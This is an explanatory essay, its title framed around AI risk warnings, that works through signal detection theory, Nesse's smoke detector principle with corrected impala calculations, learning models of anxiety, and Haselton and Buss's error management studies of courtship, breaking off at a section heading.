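# Error management theory and the smoke detector principle: how many false alarms about AI risk are justified?

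## Two kinds of error and where to set an alarm

The smoke detector principle, from evolutionary medicine, and error management theory, from evolutionary psychology, both explain why living things so often react to dangers that are not there. A needless reaction usually wastes a little energy, while a missed danger can be fatal, so an animal that waits for certainty may do worse than one that startles easily. Randolph Nesse, in *The smoke detector principle* (2018), applies this idea to bodily defences such as panic, cough and fever. Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), apply it to human judgement, building on earlier work by Haselton and David Buss. The same reasoning bears on warnings about artificial intelligence, where the possible losses are very large and people disagree about the evidence. Working out how many false alarms it can justify, there or anywhere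 else, requires signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty that is older than either explanation.

### Four outcomes

A household smoke alarm is a simple example, with four possible outcomes. If there is a fire, the alarm can sound (a hit) or stay silent (a miss, or false negative). If there is no fire, it can sound (a false alarm, or false positive) or stay silent (a correct rejection). Errors are hard to avoid because a smouldering sofa and a pan of bacon can send about the same amount of smoke to the sensor.

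Most detectors produce some readings that could occur whether or not the thing they are meant to detect is present. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of pressure inside the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. Healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. The doctor still has to decide, and the consistent way to do so is to set a threshold, say 30, and treat every reading at or above it as a sign of disease.

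The heights of the curves also show how strong a reading is as evidence. At 30, the curve for diseased eyes is about twice as high as the curve for healthy ones, so a reading of 30 is about twice as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. At 20 the ratio is about one half, so the reading counts in favour of health. A doctor can state the threshold as either a pressure or a likelihood ratio, and a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1 favours neither answer.

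### Threshold and sensitivity

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an illustration from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and raises false alarms for 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95 cancers but increases the false alarms to 50. Unless the evidence improves, the radiologist cannot catch the extra 15 cancers without raising the extra 30 false alarms.

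The distance between the two curves is separate from the position of the threshold. Researchers measure it between the averages of the curves, in standard deviations, and call it sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Here "sensitivity" always means d′, but the word has other uses. People who complain that a smoke alarm is too sensitive usually mean that its threshold is too low, and Landy notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that in medicine the "sensitivity" of a test is its hit rate.

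In the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, the psychologist John Wixted (2026) imagines two people who study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from a mixture of those faces and 25 new ones. The first person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly claims to know half of the new ones. The first person gets 84% of the answers right and the second gets 74%, but d′ is 2 for both, so their memories are equally good. The second person scores lower because they say "old" on weaker evidence.

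A count of hits alone is even less informative. Psychologists have known for decades that people on a long watch detect fewer rare events as time passes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that this decline could come from a loss of sensitivity, which should increase the number of false alarms, or from a stricter threshold, which should reduce it. If the task produces hardly any false alarms to begin with, researchers cannot tell which has happened.

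Only better evidence reduces both errors. In one study that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read a set of mammograms in their usual way. Months later they read the same set with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer for each case. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, meaning that 20% of harmless cases set off a response, they caught 80% of the cancers, up from 67%. They could instead have kept the share of cancers caught the same and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%.

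Makers of smoke alarms have had to attempt something similar. The American standard now includes two new fire tests, with flaming and smouldering polyurethane foam, and a test in which the alarm must stay quiet while hamburgers broil. The new standard took effect on 30 June 2024, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Lowering an alarm's threshold would help it pass the foam tests but make it more likely to fail the hamburger test. *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms* (Cleary, 2016) found that no model then available would meet the new requirements. *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements* (Mensch, Veley and Cleary, 2024) compared four models that met the new standard with six older ones while bacon, toast, frozen pizza and other dishes cooked in a mock kitchen. As a group, the new models were not clearly better at staying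 quiet during cooking. But they had passed stricter fire tests, so doing about as well as the older ones in the kitchen probably reflects some gain in sensitivity.

Signal detection theory came out of military electronics. Acoustics Today (2021) traces it to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal signal detector in the 1950s. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the approach to human observers looking for a light signal against a uniformly lit background. David Green and John Swets then gave a general treatment in their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which later writers on evolved defences took as their starting point.

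### The optimal rule

The best threshold depends on how much is lost in each outcome. Suppose a response gives full protection at a loss of R, and a danger does harm H, greater than R, if nobody responds. The losses in the four outcomes are then:

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Hit: R | False alarm: R |
| Do not respond | Miss: H | Correct rejection: 0 |

Let p be the probability of danger in light of everything known so far. Responding costs R in either case, so its expected cost is

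pR + (1 − p)R = R.

Not responding costs H with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is

pH + (1 − p) × 0 = pH.

Responding is cheaper on average when R is less than pH. Dividing both sides by H gives the rule:

**respond when p > R/H.**

If responding is a twentieth as bad as the harm it would prevent, it is justified when the probability of that harm is above 5%. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the same rule to users of weather forecasts: if precautions cost a tenth of the damage that bad weather would do, they are worth taking whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives related probability thresholds for doctors deciding whether to treat, test or wait. Nesse uses the rule to explain panic.

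Full protection is a strong assumption, and the threshold is higher if the response prevents only part of the harm. If it prevents half, the threshold becomes 2R/H, so the danger must be twice as probable, given the evidence, before a response is worthwhile.

The probability p mixes two things, the strength of the evidence and the base rate, which is how often the danger is present before anyone looks at the evidence. Odds make it easy to separate them. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then takes a short form:

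odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

Write b for the base rate. The odds before the evidence are b/(1 − b). The threshold R/H, turned into odds, is (R/H)/(1 − R/H), which simplifies to R/(H − R). So p exceeds R/H exactly when

likelihood ratio × b/(1 − b) > R/(H − R),

and multiplying both sides by (1 − b)/b gives

**likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b × R/(H − R).**

Each step is reversible, so the two rules always lead to the same action. The factor (1 − b)/b measures how rare the danger is. The factor R/(H − R) is the ratio of what a false alarm wastes to what a hit saves. A hit saves H − R rather than H because the response still uses up R when the danger is real.

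Swets and colleagues credit the general version of this formula, which has separate values for all four outcomes, to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Landy derives it step by step. Stephenson (2025) reaches the same full-protection threshold for hazardous weather warnings in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*.

### When rarity cancels cost

The rarity of a threat and the harm from missing it often favour different thresholds. A baggage screener who stops a harmless suitcase annoys a passenger, while one who misses a bomb may cause the loss of an aircraft. As Landy observes, this difference in harm favours a low threshold, but the extreme rarity of bombs favours a high one. The same is true of inspecting aircraft wings for cracks. A missed crack can kill people and a false alarm wastes money, but cracks are so uncommon that even with a moderately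 strict threshold, inspectors can ground an unworkable number of sound planes.

The two pressures can cancel completely. Suppose a miss costs 20 times as much as a response, so that H = 20R, and the danger is present in 5% of situations. The likelihood-ratio threshold is then

(0.95/0.05) × R/(20R − R) = 19 × 1/19 = 1.

A threshold of 1 is neutral, so the twenty-fold asymmetry in losses has produced no tilt toward alarm. Under the simpler rule, this is because R/H and the base rate are both 5%, which makes the expected loss the same whether or not one responds before any evidence arrives. Any evidence of danger, however slight, then favours a response, and any evidence against it favours doing nothing. If the danger were rarer still, the best threshold would rise above 1 and the detector should lean against alarm, a possibility that Haselton and Nettle acknowledge for snakes that are scarce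 and not very dangerous.

Now give this detector a sensitivity of d′ = 2, with bell-shaped curves of equal width. Landy shows that on a logarithmic scale rarity and cost simply add. Measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless situations, the best threshold sits at

d′/2 + [log((1 − b)/b) + log(R/(H − R))]/d′.

The two logarithms here, log 19 and −log 19, cancel, so the threshold stays at 1, halfway between the averages of the two curves and one standard deviation from each. In a normal distribution, about 84% of cases lie above a point one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% lie above a point one standard deviation over it. The detector therefore catches about 84% of dangers and reacts to about 16% of harmless situations.

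By those figures, the detector seems rather good. In 1,000 situations, 50 of them dangerous, it produces about 42 hits and 8 misses. The 950 harmless situations produce about 799 correct rejections and 151 false alarms. So it goes off about 193 times, and 78% of those alarms are false.

This threshold is still the best available. The responses and misses together add up to a loss of about 350R, compared with 1,000R for either never responding or always responding. Moving the threshold by one standard deviation in either direction raises the loss to roughly 550R.

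The detector's false-alarm rate is 16%, because it responds to 151 of 950 harmless situations. The false share of its alarms is 78%, because 151 of its 193 responses are false. People arguing about whether an alarm is too sensitive often switch between these two measures. For a given detector, the threshold fixes the false-alarm rate. The false share also depends on the base rate, because when harmless situations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than hits.

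Medical screening can produce more false alarms than true ones. Swets and colleagues consider a company that tests its employees for HIV, in a workforce where about 3 people in 1,000 carry the virus. An employee who tests positive on both the screening test and a more conclusive follow-up test still has only a 13% probability of being infected.

Changing one number at a time in the worked example, with d′ still at 2, shows how loosely the two measures are connected.

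| Base rate | Harm of a miss | Best likelihood-ratio threshold | Dangers caught | False-alarm rate | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20R | 1 | 84% | 16% | 78% |
| 1% | 20R | 5.2 | 57% | 3% | 86% |
| 5% | 100R | 0.19 | 97% | 43% | 89% |

When the danger becomes rarer, the best detector requires stronger evidence before it sounds an alarm. Harmless situations set it off far less often, but a larger share of its alarms are false. When the harm grows instead, the best detector reacts to nearly half of all harmless situations. The share of alarms that are false is almost the same in these two cases, 86% and 89%, although one detector is biased against sounding an alarm and the other is strongly biased toward it, so that share alone cannot show which way a detector is biased. Better evidence lowers the share. With d′ = 3 in the original example, the detector catches 93%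 of dangers, reacts to 7% of harmless situations, and is wrong in 58% of its alarms.

A high enough share of false alarms does show that the threshold is too low. At the best threshold, the probability of danger is exactly R/H, so in the 20-to-1 example 95% of the alarms that rest on evidence of just that strength are false. Alarms on stronger evidence are right more often, which is why 78% of all alarms are false. If more than 95% of all alarms proved false over a long run, they would be doing more harm than they prevented. For any detector with full protection, the ceiling on the false share is 1 − R/H.

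The analysis so far assumes that the aim is to minimize average cost. Stephenson gives the example of a hazard, such as freezing weather, that strikes one day in 30 and costs ten times as much to suffer as to prevent. The hazard's rarity outweighs the cost asymmetry, so the likelihood-ratio threshold is about 3.2, and the forecasting system in the example minimizes average cost with a false-alarm rate of 8%. But a user who cares more about limiting costs in the worst month in a hundred than in the average month does best with a rate of 23%. A strong aversion to catastrophic totals is therefore a reason for more alarms, beyond the cost asymmetry already in the formula.

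Much of the evidence suggests that people often set their thresholds far from the best place. In the 1970s the US Air Force asked technicians at 17 bases to find cracks in 149 metal specimens. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. The makers of HIV tests chose thresholds for screening donated blood and didn't change them when doctors began using the tests on patients. The difference in base rates alone would move the best likelihood-ratio threshold from about 3,000 for low-risk blood donors to near 1 for visitors to methadone clinics. Laboratory subjects do somewhat better. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, report that people move their thresholds when rewards or base rates change, but often not far enough. Animals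 working for unequal rewards sometimes move theirs too far.

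## The smoke detector principle

An animal with a badly set alarm tends to leave fewer offspring, so biologists have some reason to expect that natural selection has set the thresholds of bodily defences near the best point. Yet these defences seem too easily triggered. People panic when nothing threatens them, and doctors suppress cough, fever and pain every day, usually without making anyone worse. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse concluded that a well-set detector produces much of this apparent excess.

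The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby described the idea in 1987, before it had a name, when they wrote that mechanisms for avoiding predators should err on the side of false positives. Nesse (1991) quoted the passage in *What Good Is Feeling Bad?* *Fear and Fitness* (Marks and Nesse, 1994) explained that anxiety often arises at a mere hint of danger because many false alarms may do less harm than a single failure to respond. In the same year, Nesse and the biologist George Williams named the smoke detector principle in *Why We Get Sick*. Nesse connected it to signal detection theory in a 2001 paper and gave it its fullest treatment in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). He also calls it a restatement of Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a chance of an enormous gain or loss can outweigh a small certain loss.

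In his short 2018 article, Nesse limits the principle to cases that meet three conditions: the response does little harm, failing to respond to a real danger does great harm, and the presence of the danger is uncertain. Vomiting meets all three. It uses perhaps 500 kcal, while a poison can kill. Most food contains a few molecules of some toxin, so no concentration neatly separates safe meals from dangerous ones, and a reflex that reacted to the slightest trace would empty the stomach after most meals. If the danger were unmistakable, there would be no reason for false alarms. If the response did nearly as much harm as the danger, the animal would do best to wait until it was almost sure. The principle also applies only to defences, and not to malfunctions such as seizures, paralysis and jaundice, which aren't useful at any threshold.

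### The impala and the lion

Nesse's main example is an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Suppose that fleeing uses 300 kcal and that an attack on an impala that stays put does harm equivalent to 300,000 kcal on average. If flight gives full protection, the rule derived earlier implies that the impala should flee whenever the probability of a predator is above R/H = 300/300,000 = 0.001. The impala can follow this rule without calculating anything if its nervous system reacts more readily to the kinds of noise that predators tend to make.

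The calorie figures are invented for illustration. In the 2018 article, Nesse assumes that a response uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, which puts the threshold at 1%. His later chapter, *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective* (2022), returns to a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Nobody has measured the real ratio for impalas or for people.

Nesse concludes from the impala's threshold that, of 1,000 flights "at this response threshold", 999 will be false alarms. That qualification is essential, but the later versions omit it. In the 2018 article, 99% of all responses are false alarms, and in the 2022 chapter, 999 of every 1,000 panic episodes are. In *Fear and Overreaction*, the security writer Bruce Schneier restates the figure as a 99 percent "false alarm rate", which, taken literally, would mean that 99% of harmless noises make the animal run.

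The figure of 999 false alarms in 1,000 holds only for noises exactly at the threshold, as does the 95% in the earlier 20-to-1 example. The impala also flees from all louder noises, which are more likely to come from predators, so the share of false alarms across all its flights is lower. For example, if half of the noises it hears come from predators and d′ is 2, a noise of average loudness for a predator is about 7.4 times as likely to come from a predator as from something harmless, and fleeing from it is correct 88% of the time.

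Nesse keeps the ratio of 1,000 to 1 and a d′ of 2 in his calculations. When danger and harmless noise are equally common, the best detector misses only four dangers in a million and reacts to 99.3% of harmless noises, so half of its responses are false alarms. When only 10% of noises signal danger, the best threshold rises and the share of harmless noises it reacts to falls to 91%, but false alarms rise to 89% of its responses.

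The share of flights that are false alarms can come close to 999 in 1,000 if predators are rare enough. When a predator is behind one noise in 1,000, the rarity of predators offsets the greater harm of missing one, as in the 20-to-1 example. The impala then flees from 16% of harmless noises, the same false-alarm rate as the detector in that example, but 99.5% of its flights are false alarms. It runs far less often than the impala that is wrong in only half its flights, which runs from practically everything it hears.

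Nesse introduces these figures with a milder case, in which a miss is ten times as harmful as a response and danger and noise are equally common. He makes a small error in setting the likelihood-ratio threshold at 1/11. His payoff table implies 1/9, because a hit prevents nine units of harm after subtracting the harm of responding. The correction lowers the false-alarm rate from 58% to 54% and the share of alarms that are false from 37% to 35%. When a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a response, the difference is negligible.

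### How much better evidence helps

Nesse makes a more important mistake about sensitivity. For the case where danger is behind 10% of the cues, he raises sensitivity (d′) from 2 to 4 and writes that this "improves things only a little". He says the best threshold and the false-alarm rate stay the same, while the share of alarms that are false drops from 89% to 65%.

Those statements cannot all be true. The detector catches nearly every danger in both cases, so out of 1,000 cues it makes about 100 hits. For 65% of its alarms to be false, it must also make about 185 false alarms, which is about 21% of the 900 harmless cues. The false-alarm rate has therefore fallen from 91% to 21%. If it had stayed at 91%, the share of alarms that are false would have stayed at 89%.

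The confusion probably comes from the two ways of stating a threshold. When d′ rises from 2 to 4, the best threshold stays at about 0.009 as a likelihood ratio, but as a loudness it moves from 1.36 standard deviations below the average harmless noise to 0.82 above it. It moves because an ordinary rustle is much stronger evidence of safety when the curves are further apart. At d′ = 2, a noise of average harmless loudness is about 7 times as likely to be harmless as dangerous, before allowing for the base rate. At d′ = 4, it is about 3,000 times as likely, so the impala can keep grazing.

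The figures below are for the same example, recomputed at several levels of sensitivity, assuming that 10% of cues come from a real danger and that a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a response.

| d′ | Dangers missed | False-alarm rate | False share of alarms | Total loss per 1,000 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | almost 100% | 90% | 1,000R |
| 2 | 0.04% | 91% | 89% | 961R |
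| 3 | 0.11% | 53% | 83% | 682R |
| 4 | 0.07% | 21% | 65% | 359R |

An impala that always fled would lose 1,000R, and one that could tell lions from mice perfectly would lose 100R. At d′ = 1, the evidence is so weak relative to the stakes that the best policy is to run from everything. At d′ = 2, listening reduces the loss by only 4% compared with not listening. Raising d′ from 2 to 4 cuts the total loss by more than 60%.

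In 2018, Nesse took a different view from the earlier paper and wrote that more information can reduce false alarms without compromising safety. The impala calculation supports this. If the impala at d′ = 4 kept its miss rate at the old 0.04%, its false-alarm rate would still fall to 26%. So even when many false alarms are justified for a given detector, they can be a good reason to look for a better one.

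### Responses that come in degrees

Panic and vomiting are mostly all-or-nothing. Fever, coughing, pain and everyday worry vary in strength, so the body has to regulate how strongly it responds as well as whether it responds. Nesse assumes that the early units of a defence provide most of the benefit. Coughing twice an hour may help a lot against a bronchial infection, while coughing four times an hour uses twice the energy but is unlikely to help twice as much. The best level is the point at which one more unit would do more harm than it prevents. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, half-seriously offers this as "Nesse's Second Law".

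He illustrates it with a simple pair of curves. At a level of defence L, the defence costs 0.05L and the harm that remains is 1/(L + 0.1). The total is

0.05L + 1/(L + 0.1),

which is smallest where an extra unit of defence costs exactly as much as it saves:

0.05 = 1/(L + 0.1)².

This gives an L of about 4.4. With no defence, the harm would be 10. At the best level of defence, the burden of the defence and the remaining harm are each 0.22.

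The two costs are nearly equal only because of the numbers chosen. Suppose that mounting any defence adds a fixed cost of 1. The best level of defence stays the same, because a fixed cost doesn't affect whether the next unit of defence is worthwhile. But the total cost of the defence rises to 1.22, more than five times the remaining harm. The defence would seem worse than the disease to the patient, who never sees the harm of 10 that it prevented.

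Bodies cannot control their responses exactly, and an error in one direction can be much more harmful than an equal error in the other. In the same example, a defence three units too weak adds 0.31 to the total, while one three units too strong adds only 0.06. If the response is equally likely to come out three units above or below its target, the best target rises from 4.4 to 6.3. Defences can therefore seem excessive even without false alarms, when the body has correctly detected a real infection and only the size of its response is uncertain.

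A weaker defence can also be the better one, when too much would do more harm than too little. A higher temperature helps the body to fight an infection, but once it is high enough to make seizures likely, the harm from fever rises sharply. A body that cannot hold its temperature exactly should therefore aim somewhat below the level that would be best with perfect control. Diarrhoea clears out pathogens but can kill by dehydration. Marks and Nesse add that too much coughing can cause a cerebral haemorrhage. The best setting therefore depends on whether too much defence can be disastrous, as too little can, and on how close that point is.

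### Small costs that add up

A response that is a small burden once may become a large one if people repeat it every day for decades. Nesse observes that wearing a seatbelt is unnecessary 999 times out of 1,000 but that sensible people wear one anyway. However, he doubts that the similar ban on parking beside fire hydrants is justified. He writes that the chance of firefighters needing a particular hydrant on a particular day is below 1 in 100,000. He suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters beside hydrants and gave the money to the fire department.

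Nesse does not calculate whether the ban is worthwhile, but the rule for all-or-none responses can be used to do so. If the chance that firefighters will need the hydrant on a given day is 1 in 100,000, the ban is worthwhile only if keeping the hydrant clear saves more than 100,000 times the value of a day's parking when they do. If the space is worth $10 a day, that comes to $1 million each time firefighters use the hydrant. The saving includes only the extra damage that a parked car would cause by delaying the crew or making them run a hose around it, not all the damage from the fire. The ban might still pass this test in a dense city with expensive buildings, but the fact that a fire is far worse than a lost parking space is not enough to show that it does.

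### Thresholds that move with experience

In all these examples the threshold stays fixed, but real animals adjust theirs. A sea slug withdraws less each time an experimenter touches it. Psychiatrists rely on the same kind of adjustment when they treat a phobia by keeping the patient close to the feared object until the fear subsides. Experience can also lower a threshold. According to Nesse, each attack by a predator suggests that predators are common nearby, and each narrow escape suggests a thinner margin of safety, so the animal should become easier to alarm.

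Bateson, Brilot and Nettle (2011), in *Anxiety*, derive two predictions from this. The threshold should fall as threats become more common, although this can reverse in later models of repeated decisions. It should also fall as the animal becomes more vulnerable, that is, as an undetected threat would do it more harm. Observations of animals fit both predictions. Belding's ground squirrels show stronger anxiety-like responses in populations that face more predators. Animals without cover are more watchful, and reef fish have a weaker stress response if they have had access to cleaner wrasse, small fish that keep them healthier by removing their parasites.

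Bateson and colleagues also claim that the ratio of false alarms to hits should rise with both the frequency of threats and the animal's vulnerability. They are right about vulnerability but wrong about frequency. In Nesse's figures, raising the share of dangerous cues from 10% to 50% increases the share of harmless cues that trigger an alarm from 91% to 99%. But the number of false alarms per hit falls from about eight to one, because harmless cues no longer outnumber dangerous ones nine to one.

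An adjustable threshold can also keep falling without any real danger. According to Nesse, a panic attack with no external cause lowers the threshold as a real danger would. This makes another attack more likely, and that attack lowers the threshold further. The 2022 chapter describes how this can start in a hospital. A doctor tells a frightened patient that the heart does not seem to be the problem, but that the patient should come back at once if the symptoms return. The patient begins to watch for a fast heartbeat, inevitably notices one, and becomes afraid, which speeds up the heart. About half of patients with panic attacks also develop agoraphobia and avoid going out, which might be sensible if a predator had attacked them on several recent trips. Nesse suggests that antidepressants can do more than suppress the symptoms, because some months without attacks may allow the threshold to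 rise again.

Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, see the same risk in chronic pain. Repeated tissue damage lowers the pain threshold, which helps protect the injured part but also produces more pain. They speculate that the body has further mechanisms to stop this cycle, and that chronic pain may develop when those mechanisms fail.

Panic disorder is still not a useful adaptation, and Nesse calls it a crippling disease. The smoke detector principle explains single false alarms in a healthy system, but not why a minority of people have so many more of them than everyone else. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) study this difference in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, using a model of a fox that must learn how dangerous its surroundings are.

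The fox comes across a series of burrows, each holding either a rabbit, which gains it 1 unit, or a badger, which loses it 1 unit. In good surroundings a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, and in bad surroundings three quarters do. The fox starts out thinking the two equally likely and learns only by digging. After one badger it is 75% sure that its surroundings are bad, and digging again will lose it a quarter of a unit on average. The optimal fox digs anyway, because the information could benefit it for the rest of its life. Once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, it is 90% sure that its surroundings are bad and stops digging, so it never finds out whether it was just unlucky.

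After 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in good surroundings wrongly believe that they are in bad ones. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad surroundings make the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too bold keeps digging and soon meets enough badgers to correct its belief. When a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, the chance that a fox will ever have found two more burrows with badgers than without is (1/3)², or one in nine, which is close to the 11.1%. Any bolder rule would do worse on average. When Meacham and Bergstrom let the fox listen at the burrow before deciding whether to dig, the gap narrows to 8.8% against 4.5%.

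These over-cautious foxes followed the best available rule for learning, but bad luck left them with a false picture of the world, and they lose food because of it. The false alarms of Nesse's impala, by contrast, are the right choice given its evidence and what is at stake. Meacham and Bergstrom's model also suggests that exposure therapy works because it makes patients collect the evidence they have been avoiding. They acknowledge that the model leaves out the vicious circle in which fear produces its own symptoms, so it complements Nesse's account of panic.

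### Are the body's thresholds well set?

The principle shows that a well-set defence can produce frequent false alarms. Showing that a particular defence is well set would take measurements, which are scarce. Nesse wrote in 2005 that he could not find any data on the distributions of signal and noise for the body's defences. He inferred that danger and noise must usually be separable, because our alarms do not go off constantly, but that the two may overlap considerably for some dangers, because many people feel a great deal of anxiety when nothing is wrong.

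The first of these observations is also a reason not to treat his worked figures as a description of real animals. With d′ at 2, a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 and danger behind a tenth of all cues, the best detector reacts to 91% of harmless noises. Impalas that reacted that often could hardly graze, so their evidence must be better than that, or predators rarer, or the cost ratio smaller. Without the distributions, nobody can tell which of these is true, or distinguish a body with poor evidence and the right threshold from one with good evidence and a threshold that is too low, because both produce many false alarms.

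There is better evidence that defences are useful at all. People born unable to feel pain accumulate injuries to their skin and joints and tend to die young. Bateson and colleagues cite studies in which people with little tendency to anxiety survived less well over the long term than people with a moderate tendency, and Meacham and Bergstrom attribute part of this to accidents in early adulthood. These findings show that too little defence is harmful, but not that the usual amount is best. Nesse notes that people differ greatly in how easily they become anxious, which could mean that a wide range of anxiety levels served people about equally well in the past, or that the level of danger varied a lot from place to place.

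Some of the missing measurements look feasible. Nesse proposes recording how much fever increasing doses of endotoxin, a bacterial poison, cause, and how much vomiting results from increasing doses of toxins in the gut. He suspects that drug companies' screening trials already contain useful data. The harm from a missed response is much harder to estimate. With predators, for example, it depends on how often they attack, how much damage they do and how easily the animal could have escaped anyway.

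### When to silence an alarm

Doctors routinely block defences, and Nesse developed the principle largely to help them decide when this is safe. If most responses are unnecessary on the occasion when they happen, or stronger than they need to be, then drugs can often relieve the suffering without doing harm, as with the fever and discomfort of a cold. Explaining the principle can also help patients. Nesse reports from his own practice, not from a trial, that after he began telling people with panic disorder that their attacks were false alarms in a useful system, many stopped looking for a heart or brain disease and could finish their behaviour therapy.

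By the same reasoning, blocking a defence can seem safer than it is. If doctors blocked 1,000 responses at the impala's threshold, nothing bad would happen in 999 cases, but the harm in the remaining case would equal the total benefit to the other patients. A doctor could therefore suppress a defence hundreds of times, see no ill effects, and still be doing no good on balance. Nesse's main example is cough after surgery, which clears the lungs. Suppressing it is usually harmless but occasionally leads to pneumonia. Antidiarrhoeal drugs can worsen infection with *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery. Nesse and Schulkin report that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints and deteriorate faster.

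Taken strictly, the principle even implies that blocking a well-set defence at random should do more harm than good, since such a defence goes off only when it helps on average. Treatment is still worthwhile for two reasons. First, a doctor often has better evidence than the body does. Someone who knows from an examination that the infection is a cold is like an impala that can see behind the bush. Nesse writes in *What's Your Law?* that blocking brings a net benefit only if we can anticipate when the normal response is likely to be essential. Second, natural selection shapes defences by their effects on reproduction, while patients also care about misery. A night of pain that hardly affects reproduction may be well worth preventing.

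For many common treatments, the necessary studies did not exist when Nesse reviewed them in 2005. Researchers knew that bringing down a fever makes chickenpox last slightly longer, but they did not know how it affects influenza or whether sprays for a runny nose prolong respiratory infections. Nesse was equally worried that doctors might apply the principle too rigidly. He wrote that much of the suffering defences cause is unnecessary on the particular occasion, so withholding treatment on the basis of a simplified theory would also be a mistake.

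## Error management theory

The smoke detector principle concerns how a body responds to uncertain danger, and people face the same problem when deciding what is true. Someone who sees a long, thin shape in the grass can mistake a stick for a snake or a snake for a stick, and the second error is much worse. Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed in *Error Management Theory* that natural selection has biased human judgement toward whichever error did less harm in the ancestral past, even where the bias makes people wrong more often.

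The theory applies when the evidence is uncertain, the same kind of decision recurred over evolutionary time, and one error reliably reduced people's chances of surviving and reproducing more than the other. Because the resulting bias reflects how much each error harmed our ancestors, people may keep it even when it no longer helps them. Haselton and Nettle point out that people learn to fear snakes and spiders on less evidence than they need to fear electrical outlets, guns or cars, which now do far more harm.

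Since the 1970s, psychologists influenced by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had explained many systematic errors as side effects of mental shortcuts. Haselton and Buss argued that some errors instead reflect how harmful different mistakes were to our ancestors.

Extending the principle from bodily defences to judgement brings in opportunities as well as dangers, since overlooking a chance to find food or a mate is also a loss. It also means that the "response" can be a belief. Haselton and Nettle treat people as believing in the snake if they behave or reason as if it were there. This leaves open whether the bias is in the belief itself or only in the choice of what to do.

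### Two studies of courtship

Haselton and Buss first tested the theory on what men and women infer about each other. They reasoned that an ancestral man who pursued an uninterested woman wasted some time and effort, while one who overlooked an interested woman lost a chance to have children. They therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, as studies since 1982 had already suggested. For an ancestral woman, the worse mistake was to trust a man who then deserted her, because she might have to raise a child alone. Doubting a committed man might only make him court her for longer. This led to a new prediction, that women would underestimate men's commitment.

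In the first study, 217 undergraduates rated statements about men and women in general, such as that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments like marriage. On a scale from 1 to 7, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52, while men rated it at 3.96. Their ratings of women's avoidance of commitment did not differ significantly. Men also saw more sexual interest than women did in acts such as smiling at someone at a party (3.70 against 3.39), but they did so for acts by either sex.

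A difference of opinion does not show who is wrong. For the second study, of 289 undergraduates, Haselton and Buss therefore used two yardsticks. A woman might understate her own sexual interest to protect her reputation, and overstate other women's because they are her rivals. If so, the truth lies somewhere between what women say about themselves and what they say about other women, and a man's estimate counts as an error only if it falls outside that range. The average ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, were:

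| What participants rated | Opposite sex's estimate | Same sex's estimate of others | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sexual interest | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's commitment | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |
| Men's sexual interest | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Women's commitment | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.04 |

As predicted, men's estimates of women's sexual interest were above both yardsticks, and women's estimates of men's commitment were below both. The other two estimates fell between the yardsticks.

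The size of the biases depends heavily on which ratings are used for comparison. Men's estimates exceeded women's self-ratings by 1.81 points but women's ratings of other women by only 0.46. For commitment, the two gaps were 1.82 and 0.28. The smaller gaps are errors only if people do not also underrate others of their own sex, which could not be checked with the study's data.

The theory also implies that the bias should disappear when there is no sexual opportunity to miss. Haselton and Buss asked 59 men about the likely intentions of a sister, and the men saw less sexual interest in her behaviour than in other women's (−1.03 against 0.02), as the theory predicts. But 72 women made the same adjustment for their brothers, by a larger margin (−0.50 against 1.37), which the theory had not predicted. People may just avoid thinking of their siblings in a sexual way. Haselton and Buss acknowledged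 this and suggested that a better test would be whether men also stop overestimating the interest of women past the menopause.

### Snakes, sticks and optimism

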